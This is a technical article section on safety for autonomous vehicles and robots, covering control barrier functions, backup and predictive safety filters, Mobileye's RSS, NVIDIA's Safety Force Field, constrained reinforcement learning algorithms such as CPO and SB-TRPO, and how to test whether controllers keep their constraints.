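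A higher rate delays the braking. With a rate of 5, the car can hold its speed until it is 37.3 m away. But the designer cannot raise the rate indefinitely, because the proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but the car gets a new command only every tenth of a second. One command can use up about a tenth of the spare distance with a rate of 1, and could use up all of it with a rate above 10.

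The barrier must also depend on a quantity that the command changes immediately. If the designer chose *h* = *d*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter could not act to satisfy the condition. The 2016 paper gives a method for constructing barriers in such cases but says that the method may fail when the commands have limits.

### Barriers that the brakes cannot satisfy

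In the same paper, Ames and colleagues apply the method to adaptive cruise control. The desired speed is a soft constraint, and a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead is a hard one. In their simulation, a car with a desired speed of 22 m/s slows to the speed of the vehicle ahead when needed to maintain the gap. The first version put no limit on the force at the wheels, and the car accelerated and braked uncomfortably hard. They therefore developed a barrier that accounts for the limits of both vehicles, assuming that the acceleration and braking of the vehicle ahead stay within known bounds.

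The running example shows what can go wrong without such a refinement. For a stationary obstacle, the 1.8-second rule gives *h* = *d* − 1.8*v*. With a rate of 1, the condition is

$$a \le \frac{d - 2.8\,v}{1.8}$$

At 20 m/s, no permitted command satisfies this condition once the obstacle is closer than 45.2 m, although the car could still stop in 33.3 m. A worse problem occurs at 30 m/s, where the rule classifies 54 m as safe but the car needs 75 m to stop. The rule's safe set therefore includes states in which a collision is unavoidable.

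If the quadratic programme has no solution, it returns no command, so the filter needs a fallback such as full braking. It is better to choose a barrier for which the programme always has a solution, as with the stopping distance above. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) call finding such a barrier the main difficulty of the method for nonlinear systems with limited commands.

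A designer can also keep some braking in reserve. The 2019 review shows that if a barrier condition also holds outside the safe set, it brings the system back when noise or model errors push it out. The car's barrier cannot do this because it already assumes full braking. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the condition would require braking at 7 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. If the designer calculates *h* for braking at 4 m/s² instead, the boundary at 20 m/s moves out to 50 m. A car at 48 m and at that speed then has to brake at 4.4 m/s², which is well within its limit.

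### Filters with a backup manoeuvre

When no formula for *h* is available, the designer can use a backup manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe, such as braking to a stop. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the controller's proposed command for one time step, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated trajectory avoids the failure set and ends in a known safe set, the vehicle executes the proposed command. Otherwise it executes the backup manoeuvre.

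The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger searches for a safe continuation instead of testing a single one. It solves a planning problem with the same kinds of constraints as model predictive control, including a requirement that the plan end in a safe set, but minimises only the difference between the first planned command and the proposed one. If the problem has no solution, the filter follows its last safe plan towards that set. The full version uses a model learned from data and keeps the system within its constraints for all time with a stated probability.

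The table shows how hard each filter brakes, in m/s², when the controller's command is to hold 20 m/s. The backup manoeuvre is full braking, and the predictive filter uses the viability kernel as its final set.

| Distance to obstacle | Barrier function, rate 1 | Backup switch | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 34.5 m | 5.7 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 33.3 m | 6 | 6 | 6 |

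At 34.5 m, the predictive filter brakes gently because a stop is still possible afterwards. That uses up all the spare distance, so the next command must be full braking. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and leads the system back to states where the original filter works.

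Like the fail-safe trajectories described earlier, backup and predictive filters protect the car only against behaviour that their forecast of other road users covers.

These filters can also be too cautious. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor with an obstacle as wide as the corridor and twice as fast as the robot. The obstacle passed through repeatedly, and the robot could shelter in a side pocket. With both model predictive shielding and a barrier function that they derived from the backup manoeuvre, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With a third filter, *gatekeeper*, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then went on to the goal.

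Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the robot can follow its original controller before switching to the backup. This helps because a backup that would fail now may succeed a few seconds later, once the robot has moved. The original controller was in control for 87.5 percent of time steps with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3 percent with model predictive shielding and 28.8 percent with the barrier function. In a simulated highway test, the other two filters sometimes made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, while gatekeeper never intervened.

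Gatekeeper needs a longer forecast in return. In the corridor, its forecast covered up to 10 seconds before a backup manoeuvre that could last another 12 seconds. All three filters also depend on the quality of the backup. The tests on scale racing cars showed that switching to a poor backup controller can cause collisions.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No filter can prevent every collision on a public road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives the example of a car on a highway surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves into it, the car can do nothing, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The paper's model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident and that it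 allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another vehicle.
3. Do not insist on right of way if someone else fails to yield.
4. Drive cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident that can be prevented without causing a different one.

For the first rule, let the rear car travel at *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *A*, and then brakes at no less than *b*_min. The front car brakes at no more than *b*_max. The safe distance is

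$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{A\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+\rho A)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at *b*_min or more once the response time is over. The proof that it never hits the front car is again by induction, from one safe moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the absence of collisions along the direction of travel with a machine-checked proof.

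With *A* = 2, *b*_min = 6 and a response time of 0.1 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a gap of 36.0 m to a stationary vehicle ahead. The formula of Mitsch and colleagues gives the same distance. If the car in front is also travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², a gap of 11 m is enough. But if the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops within 20 m and leaves the rear car 31 m to stop. In the worst case the rear car needs 36 m, so it hits the front car at 7.7 m/s.

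Assuming that other vehicles may brake harder makes a collision with the vehicle ahead less likely, but it increases every gap. At the extreme, the car must treat each vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulation to set the limits on assumed braking.

The rules must also be compatible. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each surrounding vehicle and obeys the strictest. This works because each rule only sets a maximum. If another rule required the car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

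### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar system from the chip maker NVIDIA. Every road user has a *safety procedure*, such as braking to a stop at a set minimum rate while keeping to the lane. A road user's *claimed set* contains the places it could occupy at each future moment if it brakes at any rate between that minimum and the physical maximum. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must do at least as much to avoid the overlap as their safety procedures would.

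A claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the procedure, so if everyone complies, the sets never overlap and there are no collisions. Suppose two cars drive towards each other, each at 20 m/s and able to brake at 6 m/s². They must start braking by the time they are 66.7 m apart, the sum of their stopping distances. If only one brakes at that point, the other hits it after about two seconds.

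The Safety Force Field considers forward and sideways motion together. According to Nistér and colleagues, this lets a car push slowly and diagonally into a congested lane, which a rule that treats the two directions separately would forbid. The Safety Force Field leaves traffic law to another layer of software, so a misread sign or traffic light cannot disable collision avoidance, and the car has to brake even for a cyclist who should have given way.

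The safety procedure for pedestrians is different and can allow for them running in any direction at full speed. At blind corners and behind parked vehicles, the system assumes that unseen road users are present and moving no faster than is reasonable. It calculates with the pessimistic end of each measurement's confidence interval. To guard against larger errors, it uses at least three perception systems and permits only the actions that a majority of them allow. The majority vote does not help if most of the systems miss the same object.

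### Robot arms and vision-language-action models

A perception error can make a correct filter unsafe. Suppose the car's sensors overestimate the distance to the obstacle by 3 m. The barrier function from the running example then makes the car slow down smoothly towards a point 3 m beyond it, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.4 m/s.

This problem is especially serious for robots with *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier-function filter to such a model without retraining it. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and a second network locates it in the image. The program fits one ellipsoid round the obstacle and another round the robot's hand, and the filter keeps the two apart.

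In simulated tasks with added obstacles, the filter raised the collision-avoidance rate by more than 50 percent and the task success rate by nearly 10 percent. The theorem guarantees that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the program has chosen the right object and fitted an ellipsoid that encloses all of it. Neither condition is certain to hold. For example, the program removes stray measurements by discarding the fifth of the obstacle's points furthest from its centre, which could leave a protruding handle outside the ellipsoid. The theorem also does not cover the robot's elbow or a second obstacle.

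Several newer filters address these gaps. *VLPSA* (2026) covers the robot's whole body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several links of the arm. Changing the failure set usually means redesigning or retraining the filter, which is impractical for a robot that does many tasks. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether a single learned filter can enforce constraints that a user states in words.

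*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) removes perception and model error by giving the filter an exact simulator to predict the outcome of each action. The filter improved safety in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by between 11.5 and 30.8 percentage points. But accurate prediction does not help if the filter has no good alternative to choose. In one combination, the share of safe episodes rose from 40.4 to 63.4 percent, which left more than a third unsafe.

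When the dynamics are unknown, a program can learn both the model and the barrier from experience. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) require the expected value of *h* after each step to be at least a fixed fraction of its value before the step. This puts an upper limit on the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a given number of steps, but does not guarantee that it stays inside.

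### When the filter and the policy do not fit together

A filter can permanently stop a robot short of its goal. Suppose the goal is directly behind a long wall and the controller always proposes to move straight towards the goal. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall. The rest moves the robot along the wall to the point closest to the goal, where it stops. If someone pushes it sideways, it returns to the same point. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) analyses such resting points. The robot has broken no constraint, but it needs a planner that can find a way round the wall.

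Interventions can also put a learned policy in situations that were absent from its training. A VLA model usually learns from demonstrations in which a person moves the arm along much the same path each time. If the filter pushes the arm off that path to avoid an obstacle, the model may be unable to continue the task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of demonstrations fixed but varied their paths, for example by curving them to the left or right. On a real robot arm with a filter, policies trained this way were both safe and successful in up to 90 percent of runs, compared with 0 percent for the ordinary policies.

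If the varied demonstrations alone resemble the filtered robot's experience more closely than the original data does, the mixed training data provably does too. A designer cannot check that condition in advance, because the robot's experience depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings.

Training with the filter switched on avoids this mismatch but may make the policy depend on the filter. When the obstacle is 40 m away, the barrier function replaces proposals to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold the speed or brake at 3 m/s² with the same command, to brake at 4 m/s². If the cost depends only on what the car does, all three proposals cost the same, so training gives the policy no incentive to brake by itself. If the filter later missed an obstacle, nothing else would slow the car. The designer can discourage this dependence by adding a cost for every correction. *Safety with Agency* mentions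 a related method, in which the planner predicts the filter's interventions and takes them into account.

### Waymo and Tesla on separate safety checks

Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about whether a learned driver needs a separate check. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses one. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a validation layer in the car that verifies the learned model's trajectories. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which makes the check easier. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) called this design "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale.

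The post describes the layer as a "hard backstop" that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. It also says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned check can make mistakes, so the layer does not provide a proof like those for RSS or a barrier function.

Tesla's self-driving system used to be modular, with explicit code, because that was easier to debug. The company replaced the code with an *end-to-end* system, in which a neural network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, on the reason: "codifying human values was really difficult."

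Elluswamy's argument is strongest for decisions that a safety filter does not have to make. Whether to cross a double line to pass a parked van depends on a balance of interests that is hard to write down, as the attempts to rank traffic rules showed. The distance a car needs to stop does not depend on anyone's values, but a filter's assumptions about other people do. Someone has to choose how hard to assume the car ahead might brake, and that choice balances the risk of a collision against the flow of traffic.

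Waymo cites its safety record as evidence, reporting a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. This figure covers the whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads, so it does not show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo has also had to recall its software more than once. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start, and that better AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

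There is also evidence for Tesla's side. Waymo trains its own driving model end to end, and its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees that nobody can list all the variables that make a good driver. In simulation, Gigaflow's learned policy drove millions of kilometres between incidents. These results show that learning can produce a very good driver, but not that a separate check is unnecessary.

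The companies' systems may differ less than their public statements suggest. Understanding AI points out that Wayve, another company known for end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in a diagram of its model. End-to-end is a way of training a network, so a designer can still put a filter after the network. The experiments with robot arms support this combination, provided training prepares the policy for the filter's corrections.

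## Training a policy under constraints

A safety filter corrects commands that a policy has already chosen. A designer can also build the limit into training, so that the policy proposes fewer unsafe commands. Most algorithms that do this solve the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, maximising expected reward while keeping expected violations under a limit.

If training takes place in a simulator, only the finished policy has to respect the limit, but a robot that learns in a real workshop has to be safe from its first attempt.

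### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method converts the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Let *J_r* be the expected reward of a policy, *J_c* its expected number of violations, ξ the limit and λ the penalty per violation, also called the multiplier. The method looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \xi\big)$$

In each round, the program runs the current policy and records rewards and violations. It then changes the policy slightly to increase the reward minus λ times the violations. Finally it updates the penalty, using the measured average number of violations and a step size η:

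$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - \xi)\big\}$$

Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, the penalty is 100 and η is 500. If the car collides on 30 of 1,000 trips, it exceeds the limit by 0.02, so the penalty rises to 110. If a later policy collides on 4 of 1,000 trips, the penalty falls by 3. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty. However, the penalty changes only after violations have happened, so during training the policy can swing between colliding too often and driving too cautiously.

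### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method from 2017, predicts how each change to the policy will affect constraint violations and makes only changes predicted to satisfy the constraints. These predictions are accurate only for small changes, so CPO keeps each update within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ little from those of the current policy.

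From a batch of recorded trips, the program estimates the gradients *g_r* and *g_c*, which describe how reward and violations change with the parameters of the network. It then looks for the parameter change Δ that solves

$$\max_\Delta\ g_r\cdot\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c + g_c\cdot\Delta \le \xi, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta \le \delta$$

The matrix *F* converts a change in parameters into an approximate change in action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

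If no policy in the trust region is predicted to comply, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which reduces violations as much as the trust region allows and ignores the reward. Suppose the car collides on 3 percent of its trips, the limit is 1 percent, and each step can remove at most half a percentage point. CPO then takes four recovery steps before it optimises the reward again.

### Why a limit of zero is difficult

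The obvious limit for collisions is zero. With that limit, a constrained Markov decision process expresses exactly the requirement that the car never collide, even if violations are discounted. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain why both kinds of algorithm have trouble with a zero limit.

In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier can only rise, because the measured number of violations is never below the limit. If an untrained policy crashes on half its trips, the penalty in the example above rises by 250 per round and stays high even after the policy has learned to drive. An oversized penalty does no harm in theory, as the results on fixed penalties showed, but in practice it can teach the policy to stay parked. A smaller step size slows the rise, but the penalty may then still be too low when training ends.

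Wagner and colleagues show that CPO can get stuck in recovery, using a problem with two decisions. The policy first chooses whether to enter a second state, which earns a reward. Once there, it chooses between a safe action and one that causes a violation. The best policy always enters the second state and takes the safe action.

A policy that starts by choosing at random takes some risk whenever it enters. Recovery steps improve its choices inside but never make it enter more often, since that would add risk. Recovery never ends, because the probability of the unsafe action shrinks but never reaches zero. If the first policy enters 10 percent of the time, CPO therefore never earns more than a tenth of the available reward.

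### Asking for part of the possible improvement

At each update, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) calculates the largest reduction in violations available within the trust region. It requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. It has no separate recovery phase. With β = 1, it is equivalent to Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO). Wagner and colleagues used β = 0.75.

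The program calculates the best step for reward, Δ*_r*, and the best step for reducing violations, Δ*_c*. It then mixes them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c$$

The method chooses the smallest μ that achieves the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the collision rate by 0.2 percentage points and the safety step would lower it by 0.5. The required reduction is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 points, so μ is (0.2 + 0.375)/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.82.

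For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that the ideal version with β below 1 converges to the fewest possible violations and the best reward among policies that achieve this minimum. The practical version has a weaker guarantee. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each update reduces violations and does not lower the reward, as long as the safety step doesn't conflict with improving the reward.

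### Eleven algorithms at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. In five of the tasks, a small wheeled or sliding robot had to drive in circles within boundaries, push a box to a target or reach a goal among hazards. In the other two, a hopping robot and a swimming robot had to respect a speed limit. Each algorithm was run five times from different random starting points, training for 20 million steps per run with a cost limit of zero.

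The table shows results for Point Goal, in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. The reward is negative if the robot mostly moves away from the goal. *Safe reward* is the average reward with the reward set to zero for every episode that has a violation.

| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Average reward | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO (a variant of CPO) | 88% | −2.5 | −2.2 |
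| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 0.95 |

The safest policies hardly attempted the task. In videos of a similar task with a car-like robot, CPO and C-TRPO stayed away from the area with the goal and the hazards, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian drove through it recklessly. SB-TRPO is a compromise between these extremes. FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same problem as CPO in a simpler way, had the highest safe reward but violated the constraint in two out of three episodes. Its lead in safe reward could be due to chance, because its results varied widely between the five runs.

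SB-TRPO did much better on the easier tasks, with 98 to 100 percent of episodes clean on the speed-limit tasks and 99 percent when driving in circles. On the four pushing and goal tasks, no algorithm exceeded 93 percent, which CPO reached on one task, again with a negative reward.

The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO, because most of the other algorithms were designed for limits above zero and ran with default settings, whereas Wagner and colleagues chose β after trying values between 0.6 and 0.9. Their search also showed a nearly linear trade-off, with higher values of β giving more safety and less reward.

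The SB-TRPO paper attributes the remaining violations partly to a lack of information. In the pushing and goal tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches something, so it learns nothing from a near miss. A batch of trips may also contain no violations, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct. Each update used a batch of 20,000 steps. If a policy fails on average once in 100,000 independent steps, 82 percent of such batches contain no failure. At ten commands a second, that policy would fail about every 2.8 hours. The paper recommends combining SB-TRPO with safeguards at run time.

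### Raising the limit to 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the cautious algorithms on four tasks with a looser limit of 15, and concluded that safety fell considerably without a matching gain in reward. The clearest case is the swimming robot, where CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 99 percent to 0.1 percent because the policy used up its allowance in almost every episode.

Their conclusion fits the two Lagrangian methods better than it fits CPO and C-TRPO. On the circle-driving task, TRPO-Lagrangian's safe reward fell from 11 to 6.8, and its share of clean episodes fell from 81 to 44 percent. CPO's share of clean episodes also fell, from 99 to 54 percent, but its safe reward rose from about 1 to 8.3. On Point Goal, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 with 66 percent of episodes clean, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68 percent.

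A looser limit can therefore let a stalled algorithm make progress, but the designer must find a suitable limit for each task. Learning required a violation level of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on one of the pushing tasks and well below 1 on the speed and circle tasks. A limit chosen to make training work is little evidence of how many violations anyone would accept.

### Multipliers and peak limits

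With a peak-cost constraint, multipliers can fail completely even when the limit is above zero, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show.

In their example, a machine can stop, which earns 4 and ends the run, or continue, which earns 8, incurs a cost of 0.5 and leads to the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. If the policy stops with probability *p* at every step, its expected peak cost is (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* must be at least 0.2. Its return is

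$$\frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p}$$

which falls as *p* rises. The best permitted policy therefore has *p* = 0.2 and a return of 25.7.

No multiplier λ leads to this policy. After the penalty, always continuing scores 80 − 0.1λ and always stopping scores 4 + 0.4λ. Continuing scores higher when λ is below 152, and stopping scores higher when λ is above 152. At λ = 152 both score 64.8, far more than 25.7. A Lagrangian method will therefore favour either the policy that breaks the limit or the one that stops immediately.

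The difficulty arises partly because the policy has no memory. If the machine could choose once, at random, to continue for ever with probability 0.8 or stop immediately with probability 0.2, its expected peak cost would also be 0.4, but its return would be 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the weighted sum with the larger of two quantities. If *J* is the expected performance cost, *C* the expected peak cost, *b* its limit and β a large constant, their algorithm, RP-CRL, minimises

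$$\max\left\{\frac{J}{\beta},\ C - b\right\}$$

Training reduces the peak while it is well above the limit, and improves only performance once the policy complies. If the performance cost per step lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most 1/(β(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a β of 1,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. The algorithm also assumes the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the simulated ones, to allow for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

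RP-CRL was tested on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with gravity varied at random. After training with small variations, it had a peak cost of zero under larger ones, while a standard multiplier method exceeded the limit. However, the limit was loose. The cart was supposed to stay within 1 unit of the centre, and beyond that its cost was its distance from the centre. The limit was 2, so the cart could travel twice as far as intended and still comply.

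RP-CRL again stayed within the torque limit on a simulated running robot under altered gravity, and it earned the highest reward of the four methods. This test was milder because gravity varied less than in training. The paper does not establish whether the practical algorithm always converges.

### Minimising average cost inside a safe set

Another approach uses separate controllers for safety and average cost. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026), an emergency controller is meant to keep the system inside a given set, while a regular controller minimises the long-run average cost.

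The emergency controller maximises a survival rate Λ. If the probability of staying in the set for *n* steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, a rate of 0.999 gives about a 0.25 percent chance of lasting 6,000 steps, or ten minutes of driving. The emergency controller is trained for the case where the regular one chooses the worst possible command. The regular controller is trained as though the system will survive, which gives more weight to next states from which the system is more likely to stay safe. Both learn from experience without a model, but the emergency controller learns faster, so its behaviour is nearly fixed while the regular one learns.

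Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's estimates converge and that the resulting policy never leaves the safe set. Their proof assumes that every state in the set has an emergency command that keeps the system inside, whatever the regular controller does. The designer therefore has to supply a set with this property, not just a list of collision-free states.

The guarantee covers only the policy that learning approaches in the limit. It doesn't cover exploration during training or a policy trained for a finite time. The proof also assumes that the system can get from any safe state to any other under every policy. A policy that always brakes violates this assumption, because once the car stops, it never moves again.

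### A learned backup and a projection layer

Guaranteeing a policy's safety after finite training requires a safeguard that works even when the network has learned badly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) provides one with PS2-RL, a two-phase method that builds a safety filter into the policy.

The first phase trains a backup policy to bring the system quickly and safely into a small region where a simple, verified controller can hold it. The reward is γ*ᴺ* for a safe arrival after *N* steps and zero for a failure. For the car, this region could be the states where it has stopped short of the obstacle. With γ = 0.99 and enough room, full braking from 20 m/s takes 34 steps and gives a reward of 0.71, while braking half as hard takes 67 steps and gives 0.51. Learning to brake harder also enlarges the set of states from which the car can stop in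 time.

The second phase trains the driving policy. A final layer replaces each command the network outputs with the nearest one that keeps a safe backup available. The layer is differentiable, so training can account for its corrections. Yun and colleagues don't have to verify the learned backup, because the program simulates it from the current state at every decision. A poor backup makes the safe set smaller but doesn't let the policy leave it.

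The experiments tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a lane and on a quadrotor with ten state variables that flew a vertical loop under a ceiling. In both tasks, the path to follow crossed the safety limit, so the policy had to deviate from the path. The table covers ten training runs per method, with 1,000 test episodes each, and gives errors as typical distances from the path. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

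| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
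| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Training with a fixed high penalty produced safer policies than either CPO or the Lagrangian method, which supports the theory that a large enough penalty can replace a constraint. The fixed-penalty policy still had a few violations on the quadrotor, the largest of which was 4 mm, while PS2-RL had none and was about twice as accurate.

The learned backup accounts for much of that accuracy. It could recover from 84 percent of the relevant quadrotor states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed backup. In a separate test of the lane task with a longer backup, the learned set covered 98 percent of the viability kernel on the cross-section the researchers examined.

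Another test supports the earlier concern that a policy trained with a filter may depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained quadrotor policy, none of its episodes were safe. They also trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards. Every episode was then safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger.

The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics and a starting state from which the backup policy works. Under those conditions, the layer protects the driving policy from its first training step, though the backup policy still has to learn from failures in simulation. The researchers have not tested the method on hardware, where an error in the model could invalidate the guarantee.

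### Staying safe while learning

If nobody has a model, the program has to learn one, and collecting the data can be dangerous. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Dyna-SAuR, a method that needs only a definition of failure and some initial data from the machine.

The program trains several models of the dynamics on the same data and treats the model as unreliable where their predictions disagree. It then trains a safety filter entirely inside the model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in the reliable, safe region and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for leaving it, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 the penalty is 100, which equals the total discounted reward for staying in the region forever. A smaller term penalises the filter for blocking more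 commands than necessary.

Next, the program trains a control policy with the filter switched on and lets it act in the real environment. The data collected there make the model reliable in more situations, so the next filter can allow more actions. The car, for example, might first learn to brake at low speeds and far from obstacles, and approach them faster only once the models' predictions of its stopping distance agree.

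Eisele and colleagues tested this on a cart that had to move a balanced pole to a goal and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with. On the cart, it failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On the walker, it earned about the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian. A similar method without any safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks.

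Dyna-SAuR's caution slowed its exploration of the walker's larger state space, and its performance on the walker stopped improving early. It also lacks a guarantee like PS2-RL's, because its models' predictions can agree and still be wrong. The failure count excludes failures during the initial data collection, and both tasks were simulated, so a fall did no damage. On a real robot, someone would first have to collect that initial data safely by other means.

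## Testing whether the finished controller keeps its constraints

The guarantees from planning, filtering and training all rest on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other road users, so engineers still have to test the finished controller. A low average cost in those tests is weak evidence of safety, since even policy B from the first example would almost certainly complete 1,000 trips without a crash.

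### What to record besides average cost

Suppose engineers run two controllers 1,000 times each towards a stationary obstacle, with a required clearance of half a metre. These invented results show what an average can hide:

| Measure | Controller E | Controller F |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | 10 | 10 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Runs without any violation | 1,000 | 996 |
| Smallest spare distance | 3 m | 0.1 m |
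| Planning steps with no feasible plan | 0 | 1 in 500 |
| Runs in which the safety filter intervened | 4 | 610 |

Collisions are so rare that the first two rows cannot separate the controllers. The other rows count more frequent events, so differences appear sooner.

Spare distance, *d* − *v*²/12, is a better measure of margin than distance alone. Suppose a pedestrian steps out of the road when the car is 30 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. The car is never close to the pedestrian, but its spare distance is −3.3 m, so only the pedestrian's move prevents a collision.

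A planner with slack variables always returns a plan, so engineers should count the plans that used slack. If a filter intervenes often, the policy may depend on it, like the quadrotor policy that had no safe episodes without its final layer. Engineers can check this by switching the filter off in simulation. A filter that never intervenes may have missed the hazard.

Tests should also report violations per encounter with an obstacle, because both totals and rates per mile can mislead. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, but according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) the rate per mile fell, because the fleet drove much more. If a car meets an obstacle in its lane once every 10,000 miles and hits 1 percent of them, it has one such collision per million miles. That rate sounds respectable, but moving the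 car to quieter roads would improve it further and leave the controller just as bad at avoiding obstacles.

A better denominator is the number of encounters with the hazard. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated how Waymo's cars behave near school buses, it asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked what part remote workers played and which measures Waymo used to assess safety.

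### How many clean miles are enough?

If a controller fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

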